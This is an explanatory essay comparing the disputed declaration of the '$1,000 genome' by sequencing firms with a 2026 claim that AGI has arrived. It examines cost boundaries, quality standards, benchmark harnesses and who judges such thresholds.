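# The $1,000 Genome and Disputed Declarations of AI Capability Thresholds

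## What does it mean to declare a threshold reached?

In the early 2000s, geneticists adopted the goal of a "$1,000 genome", which meant reading all of a person's DNA for $1,000 or less. On January 14, 2014, Illumina, a leading maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced in a press release that its new HiSeq X Ten system had met the goal (Illumina 2014). A month later, the geneticist Howard Jacob wrote in *The $1,000 Genome Is Here* that the quest "appears to have been completed" (Jacob 2014). But the British news service BioNews pointed out that Illumina's figure left out data analysis and overheads such as electricity.

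Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a term for broadly human-level AI, with no agreed definition or test. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in an exchange published by the news site The New Stack and quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

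To check a declaration that the $1,000 genome or AGI has been reached, a reader first has to find out what the speaker meant by "genome" and "$1,000", or by "AGI", because other people have used each term differently.

### How laboratories sequence a genome

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases: A, C, G and T. One representative copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each person carries two copies, one from each parent, so their full genome has about 6 billion, according to the primer on sequencing costs from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

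Current machines read a genome in pieces rather than from one end to the other. A laboratory extracts the DNA, breaks it into fragments and treats the fragments so that the machine can handle them, a step called library preparation. The machine then determines the order of bases in each fragment. Each resulting string of letters is called a read, and on the machines behind the $1,000 genome a read is only 100 or 150 bases long.

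Reads contain errors and start at roughly random places, so the laboratory reads each position many times. Coverage is the average number of times a position is read. Illumina's *Sequencing Coverage* gives the standard formula, C = L × N / G, where L is the length of a read, N the number of reads and G the length of one copy of the genome. A laboratory using 150-base reads needs 30 × 3 billion / 150, or 600 million, of them to reach 30x coverage, the usual standard for short reads.

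Even when a genome is read C times on average, some positions may not be read at all. If reads fell at random, the chance of missing a given position would be e^(−C). At 6x that is about 0.25%, or some 7 million unread positions in a human genome; at 30x it is practically zero. Real reads fall less evenly, and Illumina recommends between 30x and 50x for human genomes. Vendors also often quote coverage before alignment, the step in which software matches reads to known positions. Usable coverage is lower if many reads fail to match, so it matters whether "30x" was measured before or after alignment.

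Software must then put the 600 million snippets, called reads, in order. De novo assembly uses only the overlaps between reads. Re-sequencing aligns each read to a reference genome, a standard human sequence compiled from the DNA of more than one person, and then lists the places where the new genome differs. Chrisman and Eizenga, in *The Sequencing and Assembly of the Human Genome*, compare de novo assembly to doing a jigsaw without the picture on the box, and re-sequencing to doing it with the picture. Re-sequencing is much easier, but reads may not align well where a person's DNA differs a lot from the reference. Short reads make de novo assembly hard, partly because the genome contains long stretches of repeated sequence, and a short read from inside one could belong in many places. Other technologies produce reads of 10,000 bases or more, which suit de novo assembly far better but cost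 more.

In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Kris Wetterstrand, who compiles NHGRI's cost data, and Jonathan LoTempio write that "the $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment." They add that cheap genomes depend on the first human reference genome, which NHGRI estimates cost between $500 million and $1 billion to produce. The price of a new genome doesn't include any share of that cost.

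The cost of a genome also depends on how complete and accurate the sequence must be. During the Human Genome Project, scientists distinguished a "draft" (about 90% of the genome at 99.9% accuracy) from a "finished" sequence (more than 95% at 99.99%). NHGRI estimates that in 2006 a draft human genome cost about $14 million and a finished one would have cost $20–25 million. Most human genomes that laboratories now produce are drafts.

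### What goes into the cost

The most visible expenses are reagents, the chemicals the machine uses up, and disposable parts such as the flow cell, the glass slide on which the reactions take place. The machine also depreciates, and accountants spread that loss over the genomes it reads. Other costs include labor to prepare samples and run the equipment, overhead such as electricity and administration, and the work of storing the data, aligning the reads and interpreting the differences.

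The line between the expenses that a figure counts and those it leaves out is its cost boundary. Three common boundaries fall in quite different places:

| Expense | Reagent-only cost | Production cost (NHGRI) | A fully loaded clinical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagents and disposable parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine depreciation | No | Yes, over three years | Yes |
| Labor | No | Yes | Yes |
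| Overhead | No | Yes | Not itemized |
| Initial data processing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment and interpretation | No | No | Yes |

The last column follows an estimate in *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics*, a review of sequencing in medicine, which puts a clinical genome at about $3,400 at a time when headline prices ran from $600 down to $200 on a fully used machine. But "fully loaded" has no fixed meaning. Wetterstrand and LoTempio recount that in the early 2000s NHGRI applied the phrase to costs that included developing new technology and software. NHGRI later narrowed its accounts to "production only" costs, which its well-known cost curve shows.

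Assumptions affect depreciation more than any other item. Suppose a machine costs $1 million and wears out in three years. If it reads 10,000 genomes in that time, it adds $100 to the cost of each. If it reads 1,000, it adds $1,000, which uses up the whole budget before the laboratory buys any reagents. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare*, a detailed costing of one cancer-testing workflow, found the same pattern in practice. Equipment and staff costs per case fell as the number of cases rose, while the costs of consumables and data processing hardly changed. Overhead and data analysis are the items most likely to be omitted. *Micro-costing of genetic and genomic testing in oncology*, a review of such studies, found that they consistently reported reagents but often left out data analysis or put it in a vague overhead category.

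Some cost figures are also calculated rather than taken from actual spending. NHGRI multiplies the cost of reading a million bases by 3,000 and by the coverage that the technology needs. For October 2005 that gave $767 × 3,000 × 6, or $13.8 million for a human genome, when the laboratories were working on other species. The dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, cost about $30 million over the whole project. Price also differs from cost, since a company can sell above or below its cost.

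### Benchmarks and harnesses

In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organization ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score reflects how its play compares with that baseline.

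Such a score is easy to misread. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both can be right, because the 100% figure refers to whether people can solve the games, and the 48% figure measures how efficiently a typical tester played them.

The score also depends on the harness, the software outside the model that controls which tools it can use, how many attempts it gets and what information carries over between requests. The model itself retains nothing from one request to the next. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. One was a minimal version, the same for every company's models, that carried over only the notes Astra wrote. The other also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7%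 in the first, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the second, at about $19,000. With the model set to low reasoning effort, the gap was wider, at 17.5% against 98.0%.

Both numbers are valid. The minimal harness tests all models under the same conditions, and the richer one is closer to how a developer would set up its own model. But someone who hears only "99.9%" can't tell which harness produced it. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI switched on the same two features. When the US standards agency NIST invited comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

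### Cost thresholds and capability thresholds

A cost threshold is a number in a unit everyone shares. Once two people agree on which costs to count and what the money buys, they can calculate whether the threshold has been reached, and a critic who rejects $1,000 can give another figure.

A capability threshold describes in words what a system can do. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Before anyone can test that, someone has to decide which work, which humans, and how much is "most". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could plausibly meet one definition and fail the other. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six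 levels of performance, but they did not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must perform to count as general.

Using a benchmark score in place of a verbal definition gives people a number to check, but whether the score demonstrates the ability is still a judgment. ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The $1,000 genome also depends on a verbal definition, because "genome" must be defined before anyone can determine whether one costs $1,000.

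### What a declaration has to fix

A declaration that a threshold has been reached can be checked only if it specifies six things, explicitly or by reference to a known standard. A carmaker might, for example, advertise that a car does 60 miles to the gallon.

1. The quantity measured. Here it is distance per gallon of fuel, which is different from the cost of driving a mile.
2. What is counted. For a plug-in hybrid, the figure changes enormously if the maker counts the gasoline and ignores the electricity from the wall.
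3. The minimum quality. The test car has to be the car that buyers get, with its ordinary tires and pollution controls. A stripped-down version would go further.
4. The operating conditions. Testers typically run the car on rollers in a laboratory, through a set sequence of speeds. A driver on a highway in January will see a lower number.
5. Who judges. The maker may run the test itself, under rules that a government wrote and can enforce.
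6. What follows. Buyers choose by the number, and in some countries it affects the tax on the car or brings a penalty for the maker.

In sequencing, the second item is the cost boundary. The third, minimum quality, covers coverage and accuracy, and the fourth, operating conditions, includes how many machines a laboratory owns and how busy it keeps them. For an AI system, operating conditions include the harness, and minimum quality includes how reliably the model must succeed, since one success in ten attempts is a different achievement from ten in ten. The items also trade off against each other. A laboratory that cannot sequence a genome at 30x coverage for under $1,000 may be able to do it at 15x, and the advertised price would be the same.

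None of this explains why the number should be $1,000 in particular. Nothing in a laboratory changes when the price of a genome falls from $1,001 to $999, and a study of 10,000 people saves only $20,000 on a budget of $10 million. Illumina's press release compared the achievement to breaking the sound barrier, but an aircraft meets physical changes near the speed of sound. The figure is not even round in other currencies, since $1,000 was about £600 at the time. A round number is easy to remember, and funders and competitors can aim at it for years and journalists can report it in a headline. Illumina's chief executive, Jay Flatley, called it a "psychological milestone" in the same release. Bio-IT World's *What You Need to Know About Illumina's New Sequencers* (2014) predicted that the "thousand dollar genome" pitch would win the machine a lot of headlines, and admitted that the magazine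 was not immune to the ploy. It considered a smaller machine that Illumina was launching at the same time more important for the average genetics laboratory.

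## What did the $1,000 genome originally require?

### From a joke to a grant program

In December 2001, as the Human Genome Project neared its end, NHGRI invited genome scientists to a retreat in Warrenton, Virginia, to discuss what should come next. David Schwartz of the University of Wisconsin insists that he coined "the $1,000 genome" at an NHGRI retreat that year. Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010) reports his account that he argued for a technology that could sequence a human genome in a day and, when someone asked what that should cost, answered "$1,000". NHGRI officials say they already had the phrase.

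NHGRI's summary of the Warrenton retreat, *Beyond the Beginning*, has a passage on new technology but doesn't mention a $1,000 genome. Jeffery Schloss, who went on to run the grant program, said in 2004 that the idea appeared at the end of the *Nature* article on the first human genome sequence, as Anderson reported in *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*. That would put it some months before the retreat. A decade later he gave the journalist Meredith Salisbury a different account, in which someone asked during planning what the target should be and someone else "kind of joked, $1,000". Schloss called the figure "completely ludicrous" at the time, but NHGRI put it in its strategic plan.

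Nobody calculated the number in any of these accounts. The arithmetic came later, at an NHGRI workshop in July 2002. According to the workshop summary, NHGRI's *Sequencing and Re-Sequencing the Biome!* (2002), finished sequence then cost about 9 cents a base, so a dollar bought 11 bases. A dollar would have to buy 3 million bases for a whole genome to cost $1,000. The participants thought a hundredfold cut in cost was possible within five years, mostly by combining existing technologies. They saw no physical reason why costs could not then fall by another factor of 100 to 1,000, though that would take many new ideas.

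NHGRI staff turned this into two plans, one for a $100,000 genome and one for a $1,000 genome, and the institute's advisory council approved both in May 2003. In *Concept Papers for two new DNA Sequencing Technology Development Programs* (2003), the staff estimated that a good draft genome then cost about $50 million. They expected the $100,000 and $1,000 technologies to begin producing data by 2008 and 2013, respectively.

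On February 12, 2004, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NHGRI's parent agency, published both plans as calls for grant applications. The estimated current cost was now $10–50 million, and the $1,000 program aimed to cut it by "at least four orders of magnitude", or 10,000-fold. The two targets match only at the bottom of that range, since a 10,000-fold cut from $50 million leaves a cost of $5,000. In October 2004 NHGRI announced the first grants, to 11 teams working toward $100,000 and seven toward $1,000. The program ran until 2014 and awarded about $220 million.

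### A genome as good as the 2002 mouse

The $1,000 call, NIH's *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004), defined the target. The genome had to be the size of a mammal's, about 3 billion bases. The sequence had to be at least as good as the draft mouse genome published in *Nature* in December 2002, with no more than one error per 10,000 bases. Applicants could not meet the price by sequencing only the genes or any other selected part of the genome. De novo assembly was the "ultimate goal", and re-sequencing was a shorter-term goal.

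The Human Genome Project allowed a finished sequence at most one error per 10,000 bases, or 300,000 errors in a genome. NHGRI kept this accuracy standard but relaxed the one on gaps, because closing the last gaps took skilled manual work and it wanted technology that could produce a sequence automatically.

The mouse draft supplied the rest of the standard. The mouse team had sequenced to 7.7-fold coverage, or 6.5-fold counting only bases of quality Q20 or better, which have an estimated error rate of at most 1%. Reads that are 99% accurate can still give a sequence that is 99.99% accurate, because several reads overlap at most positions and the majority corrects occasional errors. Software then joined overlapping reads into 225,000 contigs, or unbroken stretches of sequence.

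The team used read pairs to put the contigs in order. A laboratory reads both ends of a DNA fragment whose length it roughly knows. If the two ends fall in different contigs, those contigs must lie about that far apart on the chromosome. The team joined two contigs only when at least two such links supported the connection. The resulting chains, called supercontigs, have gaps in known places. The mouse draft had 7,418 supercontigs of at least 2,000 bases.

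Geneticists summarize the lengths with a figure called the N50. Half of the assembled sequence is in pieces at least that long. For the mouse draft, the N50 was 24,800 bases for contigs and 16.9 million bases for supercontigs. A supercontig of 16.9 million bases is about an eighth as long as an average human chromosome, so researchers could see the relative positions of genes that were far apart.

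Coverage figures don't capture any of this. A human genome at 30x has about four times the coverage of a mouse genome at 7.7x, but that doesn't make it four times as good. The mouse team's reads were much longer than those from the machines that later reached $1,000, and longer reads and fragments can bridge repeats that short ones cannot. More coverage doesn't help when a repeat is longer than the fragments.

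NHGRI knew this when it wrote the calls. It warned that sequence from short reads "would lack some important information", and its staff listed what that was:

- Rearrangements. A piece of chromosome may have moved or turned around, which can cause disease. To detect this, a laboratory needs good sequence running across the point where the chromosome broke, and the break often lies inside a repeat.
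- Families of similar genes. Short reads from one member may align equally well with another.
- Phase, meaning which of a person's two copies of a chromosome carries each variant. Suppose someone has two damaging variants in the same gene. If both are on one copy, the other copy still works. If there is one on each, the person may have no working copy at all. Reads too short to reach from one variant to the other cannot distinguish the two cases.

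The definition thus described a rather better product than the one later sold as the $1,000 genome. It also set no clear price for re-sequencing, the cheaper product. The original call held re-sequencing to the same standard of one error per 10,000 bases, but tied the figure of "about $1000" to a de novo draft. In the reissued call, NIH's *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies The $1000 Genome (R01)* (2006), NHGRI asked for re-sequencing costs to fall by a factor of 100, and ultimately 10,000, from the cost of comparable data at the time, so a technology could meet the goal at a price other than $1,000.

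The drafting was also sometimes careless. One passage of the $100,000 call gives the price of the mouse-quality assembly as "about $1000", and the same passage of the 2006 call for the $1,000 genome gives it as "about $100,000". Presumably someone copied each figure from the other program's text.

### Which expenses counted toward the $1,000?

The calls specify contig lengths to three digits, but not which expenses count. NIH's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004), the $100,000 call, doesn't list them anywhere, and neither do the nearly identical research goals and review criteria in its companion call. NHGRI asked reviewers to judge whether an applicant's "analysis of sequencing costs" was "well developed and accurate", so each applicant chose which expenses to count and the reviewers decided whether that choice was reasonable.

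NHGRI may have had more than reagents in mind. It told applicants that a new technology would eventually have to fit into a laboratory's whole process, from the original sample to data that met the quality standard. It also wanted machines that an average research laboratory could use, because existing methods were efficient only in a few large, well-funded centers. But it did not say that the $1,000 had to cover sample preparation, or how much an average laboratory could be expected to spend on a machine.

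The omission mattered even at the time. Participants in the 2002 workshop had put the cost of a read at very roughly $1 fixed and $1 variable, so leaving out fixed costs would have roughly halved the stated price of a genome without any improvement in sequencing.

By 2010 the difference between quoted prices and full costs was larger. David Dooling of Washington University's genome center told Bio-IT World that the cost of the Human Genome Project had included instruments, staff, overhead, consumables and computing, while the prices companies now quoted covered only flow cells and reagents. He estimated the true cost of a "$10,000 genome" at closer to $30,000. Clive Brown of Oxford Nanopore, a sequencing company, said most vendors could already claim a $1,000 genome if they counted only reagents.

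A research program like NHGRI's can work well without an exact cost boundary. The institute was choosing among ideas that would take ten years to mature, and it wanted a 10,000-fold cut, so an accounting error of a factor of two or three hardly mattered. Such an error matters a great deal to someone deciding whether the cost is now above or below $1,000.

The calls also did not assign anyone to decide whether the $1,000 genome had arrived, and they attached no consequences to its arrival. Applicants had to plan for a demonstration at the target cost and quality on "a substantial amount of DNA", such as 0.5 to 1 billion bases (between a sixth and a third of a mammalian genome), though they could propose another measure. NHGRI negotiated milestones with each team and could cut or end the team's funding if progress was poor.

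The program did very well by another measure. Schloss writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that it helped fund versions of virtually all the newer sequencing technologies now on the market.

### The Archon Genomics X Prize

For seven years, there was a judged contest that might have settled the matter. In October 2006, the X Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs competitions for new technology, offered $10 million to the first team that could sequence 100 human genomes in 10 days. The Canadian geologist Stewart Blusson funded the prize, which was named after his company, Archon.

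MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prize Matrix Sample*, a class handout from 2009, sets out the first rules. Each sequence had to cover at least 98% of the genome with no more than one error per 100,000 bases, at a "demonstrated cost" of no more than $10,000. Judges would have unrestricted access to the machines during the attempt. A team could use technology that it had developed with a government grant, but it had to use private money to build or buy the device and to run it. That rule kept a team from hiding part of the cost in a public subsidy. The handout doesn't specify which expenses a team had to include in its demonstrated cost.

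The contest allowed ten times NHGRI's target price but required far higher quality. Chad Nusbaum of the Broad Institute, a large genome center, said in Perkel's *Who Wants the X Prize* that the rules went "far beyond what anyone has done at any price". The Harvard geneticist George Church noted in the same article that the Human Genome Project had completed just 93% of the genome, with about one error per 10,000 bases. Church later changed his mind about the contest and entered it, as Katsnelson reported in *George Church Enters X-Prize Fray*.

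Nobody won the prize, and teams complained about the tight deadline and unclear judging criteria, according to Slashdot's news summary *XPrize Pulls Plug On $10 Million Genomics Competition*. Meanwhile, the price of commercial sequencing fell well below $10,000 a genome. In October 2011 the foundation rewrote the rules, as described in Bio-IT World's *Archon Genomics X Prize Revamps Rules Prior to 2013 Kick Off* (2011). Teams would have 30 days instead of 10, but the price limit dropped to $1,000 and the accuracy requirement rose to one error per million bases, or about 3,000 in a genome. The DNA would come from 100 people aged 100 or more, in the hope of finding rare genes that protect against disease. Teams also had to identify insertions, deletions and rearrangements, and to give the phase of the variants throughout the genome. These were largely what NHGRI had said short reads would miss.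 The organizers hoped the result would define a "medical grade" genome.

This was the most demanding definition of a $1,000 genome that anyone had attached money to. It also came closest to dealing with the cost boundary, since the organizers now required an "audited total cost". An auditor would still have had to make some large decisions, such as how much of a machine's price to count. If one $1 million machine from the previous section's example, which wears out in three years, could sequence all 100 genomes, 30 days of wear would come to about $27,000, or $274 a genome, leaving room for reagents and labor. If the auditor instead charged the team for the whole machine because the team had bought it for the contest, the equipment alone would cost $10,000 a genome.

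Two of the eight teams that had entered the original contest signed up: the sequencing company Ion Torrent and a group led by Church at Harvard's Wyss Institute. On August 22, 2013, two weeks before the competition was due to start, the foundation cancelled it. The foundation had never cancelled an X Prize before.

Peter Diamandis, the foundation's chief executive, announced the decision in HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation*, explaining that innovation had overtaken the prize. He argued that a prize should correct a market failure and that this one no longer encouraged innovation, as Genohub's *First XPRIZE Cancelled Due To Unexpected Innovation in Next Gen Sequencing* (2013) summarizes his case. He also said the foundation had preserved cells from more than 100 centenarians for later sequencing and developed a validation protocol to measure the overall quality of a genome sequence.

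Some critics thought he had cancelled too late. *Genomics X Prize Cancelled* (2013), a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, argued that the prize had been a poor choice from the outset, because sequencing was already improving fast and was too well funded for $10 million to make a difference. Phillippa Brice of the PHG Foundation, a British health policy group, sympathized with the entrants. NASA Watch's *$10 million Genomics X Prize canceled* (2013) quotes her remark that they came away with thanks, good wishes and "(presumably) a refund of their $25,000 entrance fee". Church and Diamandis debated the cancellation publicly in March 2014.

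Whether innovation had outpaced the prize depends on which rules are used. The foundation, now called XPRIZE, states on its current page that by 2013 the industry "had already exceeded those benchmarks". That page combines the 2011 rules' limits of 30 days and one error per million bases with the 2006 rules' price of $10,000. Harvard Medical School's *Organizers Cancel Archon Genomics X Prize* also gives the $10,000 price. But Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize* gives the limit at the time of cancellation as $1,000, as did the Wyss Institute when it entered.

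The price of sequencing had certainly fallen below the old limit, as the foundation recognized when it lowered the limit in 2011. The claim is much harder to support for the rest of the 2011 standard. XPRIZE names no one who had sequenced 100 genomes with one error per million bases and full phasing, at $1,000 each or at any other price, and the contest would have tested whether anyone could. Diamandis was probably right that companies did not need a prize to make genomes cheaper, because they already had a strong commercial reason to do so. It is less clear that anyone was paying them to make genomes ten or a hundred times more accurate.

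XPRIZE also writes that it cancelled the competition "rather than shift the goalposts", although it had shifted them two years earlier. The prize's overview, in a copy on the website Madan, allowed the foundation to change elements of the guidelines at its sole discretion.

### What each definition fixed

The table compares the definitions on the six things that a checkable declaration has to specify.

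| | NHGRI grant calls, 2004 | X Prize, 2006 rules | X Prize, 2011 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Cost of a genome of about 3 billion bases; target $1,000 | Cost per genome for 100 human genomes; limit $10,000 | Cost per genome for 100 human genomes; limit $1,000 |
| What is counted | Open; each applicant supplies a cost analysis | "Demonstrated cost", without a breakdown | "Audited total cost", without a breakdown |
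| Minimum quality | Mouse-draft assembly; one error per 10,000 bases | 98% complete; one error per 100,000 | 98% complete; one error per million; rearrangements and phase |
| Operating conditions | Mostly open | 10 days; private money for the device | 30 days; DNA from 100 centenarians |
| Who judges | Reviewers judge the grants; nobody judges the threshold | Judges with access to the machines | Judges, with a validation protocol and an audit |
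| What follows | Nothing | $10 million | $10 million, until the cancellation |

All three definitions are most exact about quality, which was the part their writers, mainly scientists, knew how to measure. They are least exact about what to count.

After August 2013, there was no contest in which a company could prove it had reached $1,000, and the grant program had never had an official test. Illumina made its declaration five months later, with neither a contest nor an official test to confirm it. When Salisbury asked Schloss in 2014 whether the field had reached the $1,000 genome, he replied, "We're approaching it, the goal has not been completely met." Schloss had run the program since it began, but the grant calls gave him no authority to rule on the question.

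## How did sequencing companies declare the $1,000 genome reached?

### Counting only the chemicals

Long before any company claimed a $1,000 genome, vendors customarily quoted only the cost of reagents. The blog ddgenome gives a worked example of how much this figure could differ from what a laboratory actually spent. Its numbers are invented but roughly realistic, and they start from the "$10,000 genome" that vendors advertised around 2010.

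The laboratory in the example pays $10,000 for reagents and flow cells. Its machine cost $600,000, lasts three years and does 40 runs a year, so depreciation is $5,000 per run, or $2,500 per genome if the machine handles two flow cells at once. Obtaining the DNA sample adds about $2,000, library preparation $200, and computer staff, storage and processing $1,850, for a subtotal of roughly $16,600. The institution then adds 50% for administration, utilities and space, which brings the cost to nearly $25,000. Finding the variants, confirming some of them by a second method and managing the project bring the total to about $30,000, the figure David Dooling gave Bio-IT World.

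The blogger suspected that marketers liked the custom because it drew attention away from the price of the machines. A more innocent reason is that manufacturers know what they charge for reagents, but not how busy customers will keep the machine, what they pay their staff or how their accountants treat equipment. Still, readers couldn't tell which expenses a headline price included. Genetic Literacy Project's *What will the $1000 genome buy?* (2013) still left open whether the $1,000 was a cost or a price, and whether it covered reagents alone or sample preparation and labor as well. It quoted Chad Nusbaum of the Broad Institute, who called the meaning of the term "the first and best question on this topic."

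### The Ion Proton, 2012

On January 10, 2012, Life Technologies (2012) began taking orders for the Ion Proton, a benchtop machine "designed to sequence the entire human genome in a day for $1,000." It came from the company's Ion Torrent division, which was later one of the two entrants in the revised X Prize. Most sequencers of the time, including Illumina's, identified bases by photographing fluorescent dyes, but Ion Torrent's machines used a disposable semiconductor chip that registered an electrical change when a base joined a growing strand of DNA. Without the optics, the machine could sell for $149,000, while its rivals cost $500,000 or more.

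The words "designed to" mattered because the chip that could read a whole genome did not yet exist as a product. The first chip, due in mid-2012, was for exomes, the 1–2% of the genome that codes for proteins. The second, the Proton II or PII, was for whole genomes and was due about six months later. Bio-IT World's *Ion Torrent Introduces New Sequencer, Touts Imminent Arrival of the $1,000 Genome* (2012) treated the $1,000 genome as a prediction for the next 12 months.

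Other coverage was less precise. MIT Technology Review's *Device Brings $1,000 Genome Within Reach* (2012) reported that Ion Torrent had already surpassed its own forecast of a whole-genome chip by 2013, and that Illumina had announced a day later that it, too, had reached the $1,000 genome. Illumina had actually announced the HiSeq 2500, a machine that could read a genome in a day, and had not said what the genome would cost.

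Life Technologies counted very few costs toward its $1,000 genome. The company said that the $1,000 included the chip and the reagents for the run, according to Scientific American's *The $1,000 Human Genome* (2012). But Isaac Ro, a Goldman Sachs analyst, reported that the chip alone would cost $1,000, which left nothing for the reagents. MIT Technology Review's *Cheap Genes* (2012), published a month later, again put the chip and reagents together at $1,000.

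Ro also noted that buyers would need another $95,000 for a server and a device to prepare samples. If a laboratory spent the full $244,000, wrote it off over four years and sequenced one genome a day, the equipment would add $167 to each genome, for a total of $1,167 excluding labor. At one genome a week, the equipment would add about $1,170 to each.

The chip then fell behind schedule. The machine shipped in September 2012 with the exome chip, which produced up to 10 billion bases per run, as Technology Networks' *Life Technologies Begins Shipping Ion Proton System* reported. A human genome at 30x needs 90 billion. Biotech Marketer's *Neil Hall is Responsible for Rising NGS Prices* (2013) remarked that Ion Torrent had "stumbled" on its road map, and the blog's earlier posts give the details:

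- In September 2012 the company was describing 20x coverage as a whole genome, so that the PII would need to produce only 60 billion bases. A laboratory that wanted the usual 30x would have to use a chip and a half, or more likely two, at about $2,000.
- By March 2013 the company had postponed the PII to the middle of that year and was promising 32 billion bases at launch. At that output, 30x would take three chips.
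- Meanwhile, a customer who wanted a human genome had to use nine of the exome chips, which cost about $9,000 and took up to a week.

Lowering the coverage to 20x maintained the price by providing less sequencing data for each genome. Few people outside the field would have noticed, since "whole genome" sounds like a fixed quantity.

When Illumina made its own announcement in January 2014, MIT Technology Review's *Does Illumina Have the First $1,000 Genome?* (2014) reported that Ion Torrent's promised capability had "yet to materialize." In scubachris's 2019 sequencing forum thread, *Ion Torrent Proton PII-PIII Chips?*, a user whose laboratory had an Ion Proton said the company never released the chip. By then Ion Torrent belonged to Thermo Fisher, which had released a new mid-range line in 2015, according to Bio-IT World's *Thermo Fisher Clarifies Its Vision for Sequencing with Release of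 Ion S5* (2015). The same forum user said a newer chip for that line held three exomes, compared with two on the original Proton chip.

### Illumina's sum, 2014

Jay Flatley announced the HiSeq X Ten at the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference, an annual meeting for investors in San Francisco. Illumina headed its press release "World's First $1,000 Genome" and listed what the price covered: typical depreciation of the machines, DNA extraction, library preparation and estimated labor. Journalists obtained the actual numbers. Bio-IT World reported the cost of a run, and Genetic Literacy Project's *The $1000 human genome* (2014) gave the breakdown per genome:

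- Reagents and other consumables. One run at the highest setting used $12,750 of them and produced 16 genomes at 30x. $12,750 / 16 = $797.
- Depreciation. Ten machines cost $10 million and lasted four years. Illumina put this at $137 per genome.
- Sample preparation and labor, up to $65.
- Total: $797 + $137 + $65 = $999.

The total is $999, and it is below $1,000 only because the output was rounded up. Spreading $10 million over four years gives $2.5 million a year, and dividing that by the $137 of depreciation per genome gives about 18,250 genomes a year. Ten machines would produce that many if each read five genomes a day, 365 days a year. But Flatley told investors to expect about 18,030 genomes a year from a system, as BioCentury's *Illumina sales and marketing update* (2014) recorded. At that output, depreciation is $139 and the total is $1,001. (Bio-IT World gave depreciation as $135,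 which would need an even higher output.) The two-dollar difference is trivial, but such a close fit suggests that someone at Illumina worked backward from $1,000, at least when setting the price of the reagents.

Illumina offered higher quality than Ion Torrent had. A run produced 1.8 trillion bases, or 112.5 billion for each of the 16 genomes, which is 37.5x coverage of a 3-billion-base genome. A laboratory could therefore lose a fifth of its data to reads that failed to align and still have 30x coverage.

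Joel Fellis, a marketing manager at Illumina, told Bio-IT World that vendors typically reported only the cost of consumables, which for Illumina would have been just under $800. Fellis said Illumina had wanted "a fully-loaded $1000 genome, not just a theoretical one." The claim was fair by industry standards, since Illumina could have advertised an $800 genome if it had counted only the costs that Life Technologies had counted two years earlier. But Illumina's "fully-loaded" cost still excluded overhead such as electricity, rent and administration.

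The $999 figure was also a forecast. No customer had a machine yet, and the first were due to ship in March. Fellis said that Illumina had already sequenced "hundreds if not thousands" of human genomes on the new system, but the company did not point to one that had cost $1,000. It could not really have done so, because the figure was an average over four years of production that had barely begun. Illumina's release quoted Eric Lander, the Broad Institute's founding director, as saying "it looks like it will be possible", which was more cautious than the release's headline.

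### The conditions

To get this price, a laboratory had to buy at least ten of Illumina's HiSeq X machines at $1 million each. The first customers were the Garvan Institute in Sydney and the sequencing company Macrogen in Seoul, which each ordered ten, and the Broad Institute, which ordered 14.

They also had to keep the machines running. A run of 16 genomes took about three days. To produce 18,000 genomes a year, a ten-machine laboratory needed 1,125 runs, or 112 to 113 on each machine. Those runs would take about 338 days, leaving 27 days a year for cleaning, repairs, failed runs and delayed samples. Over four years the laboratory would sequence 72,000 people. At $1,000 each, the total would be $72 million, according to an estimate by the blog AllSeq that Genetic Literacy Project cited. Flatley said that four such laboratories, running in 2014, could produce more human genomes than all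 the world's laboratories ever had.

Finally, the DNA had to be human. This was a restriction on use rather than a limit of the chemistry, since human DNA has the same four bases as a pig's. NHGRI had wanted a $1,000 genome for mammals in general, but Illumina offered it only for humans. A year later the company brought out the HiSeq 4000, a less powerful machine without the restriction. It cost $20 per billion bases to run, against $7 for the X Ten, according to the notes on Flatley's next conference talk in Core Genomics' *Illumina's announcements from JP Morgan* (2015). A pig's genome is nearly as large as a human's, so a pig geneticist would have paid about $2,250 for the same amount of data that cost a human geneticist $800.

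The two companies intended their machines for very different laboratories. Richard Gibbs, who ran the genome center at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, said of the Ion Proton that one could imagine it "in every doctor's office". NHGRI had similarly wanted machines that an average research laboratory could use. The HiSeq X Ten, which succeeded where the Ion Proton did not, was meant for a few very large sequencing centers.

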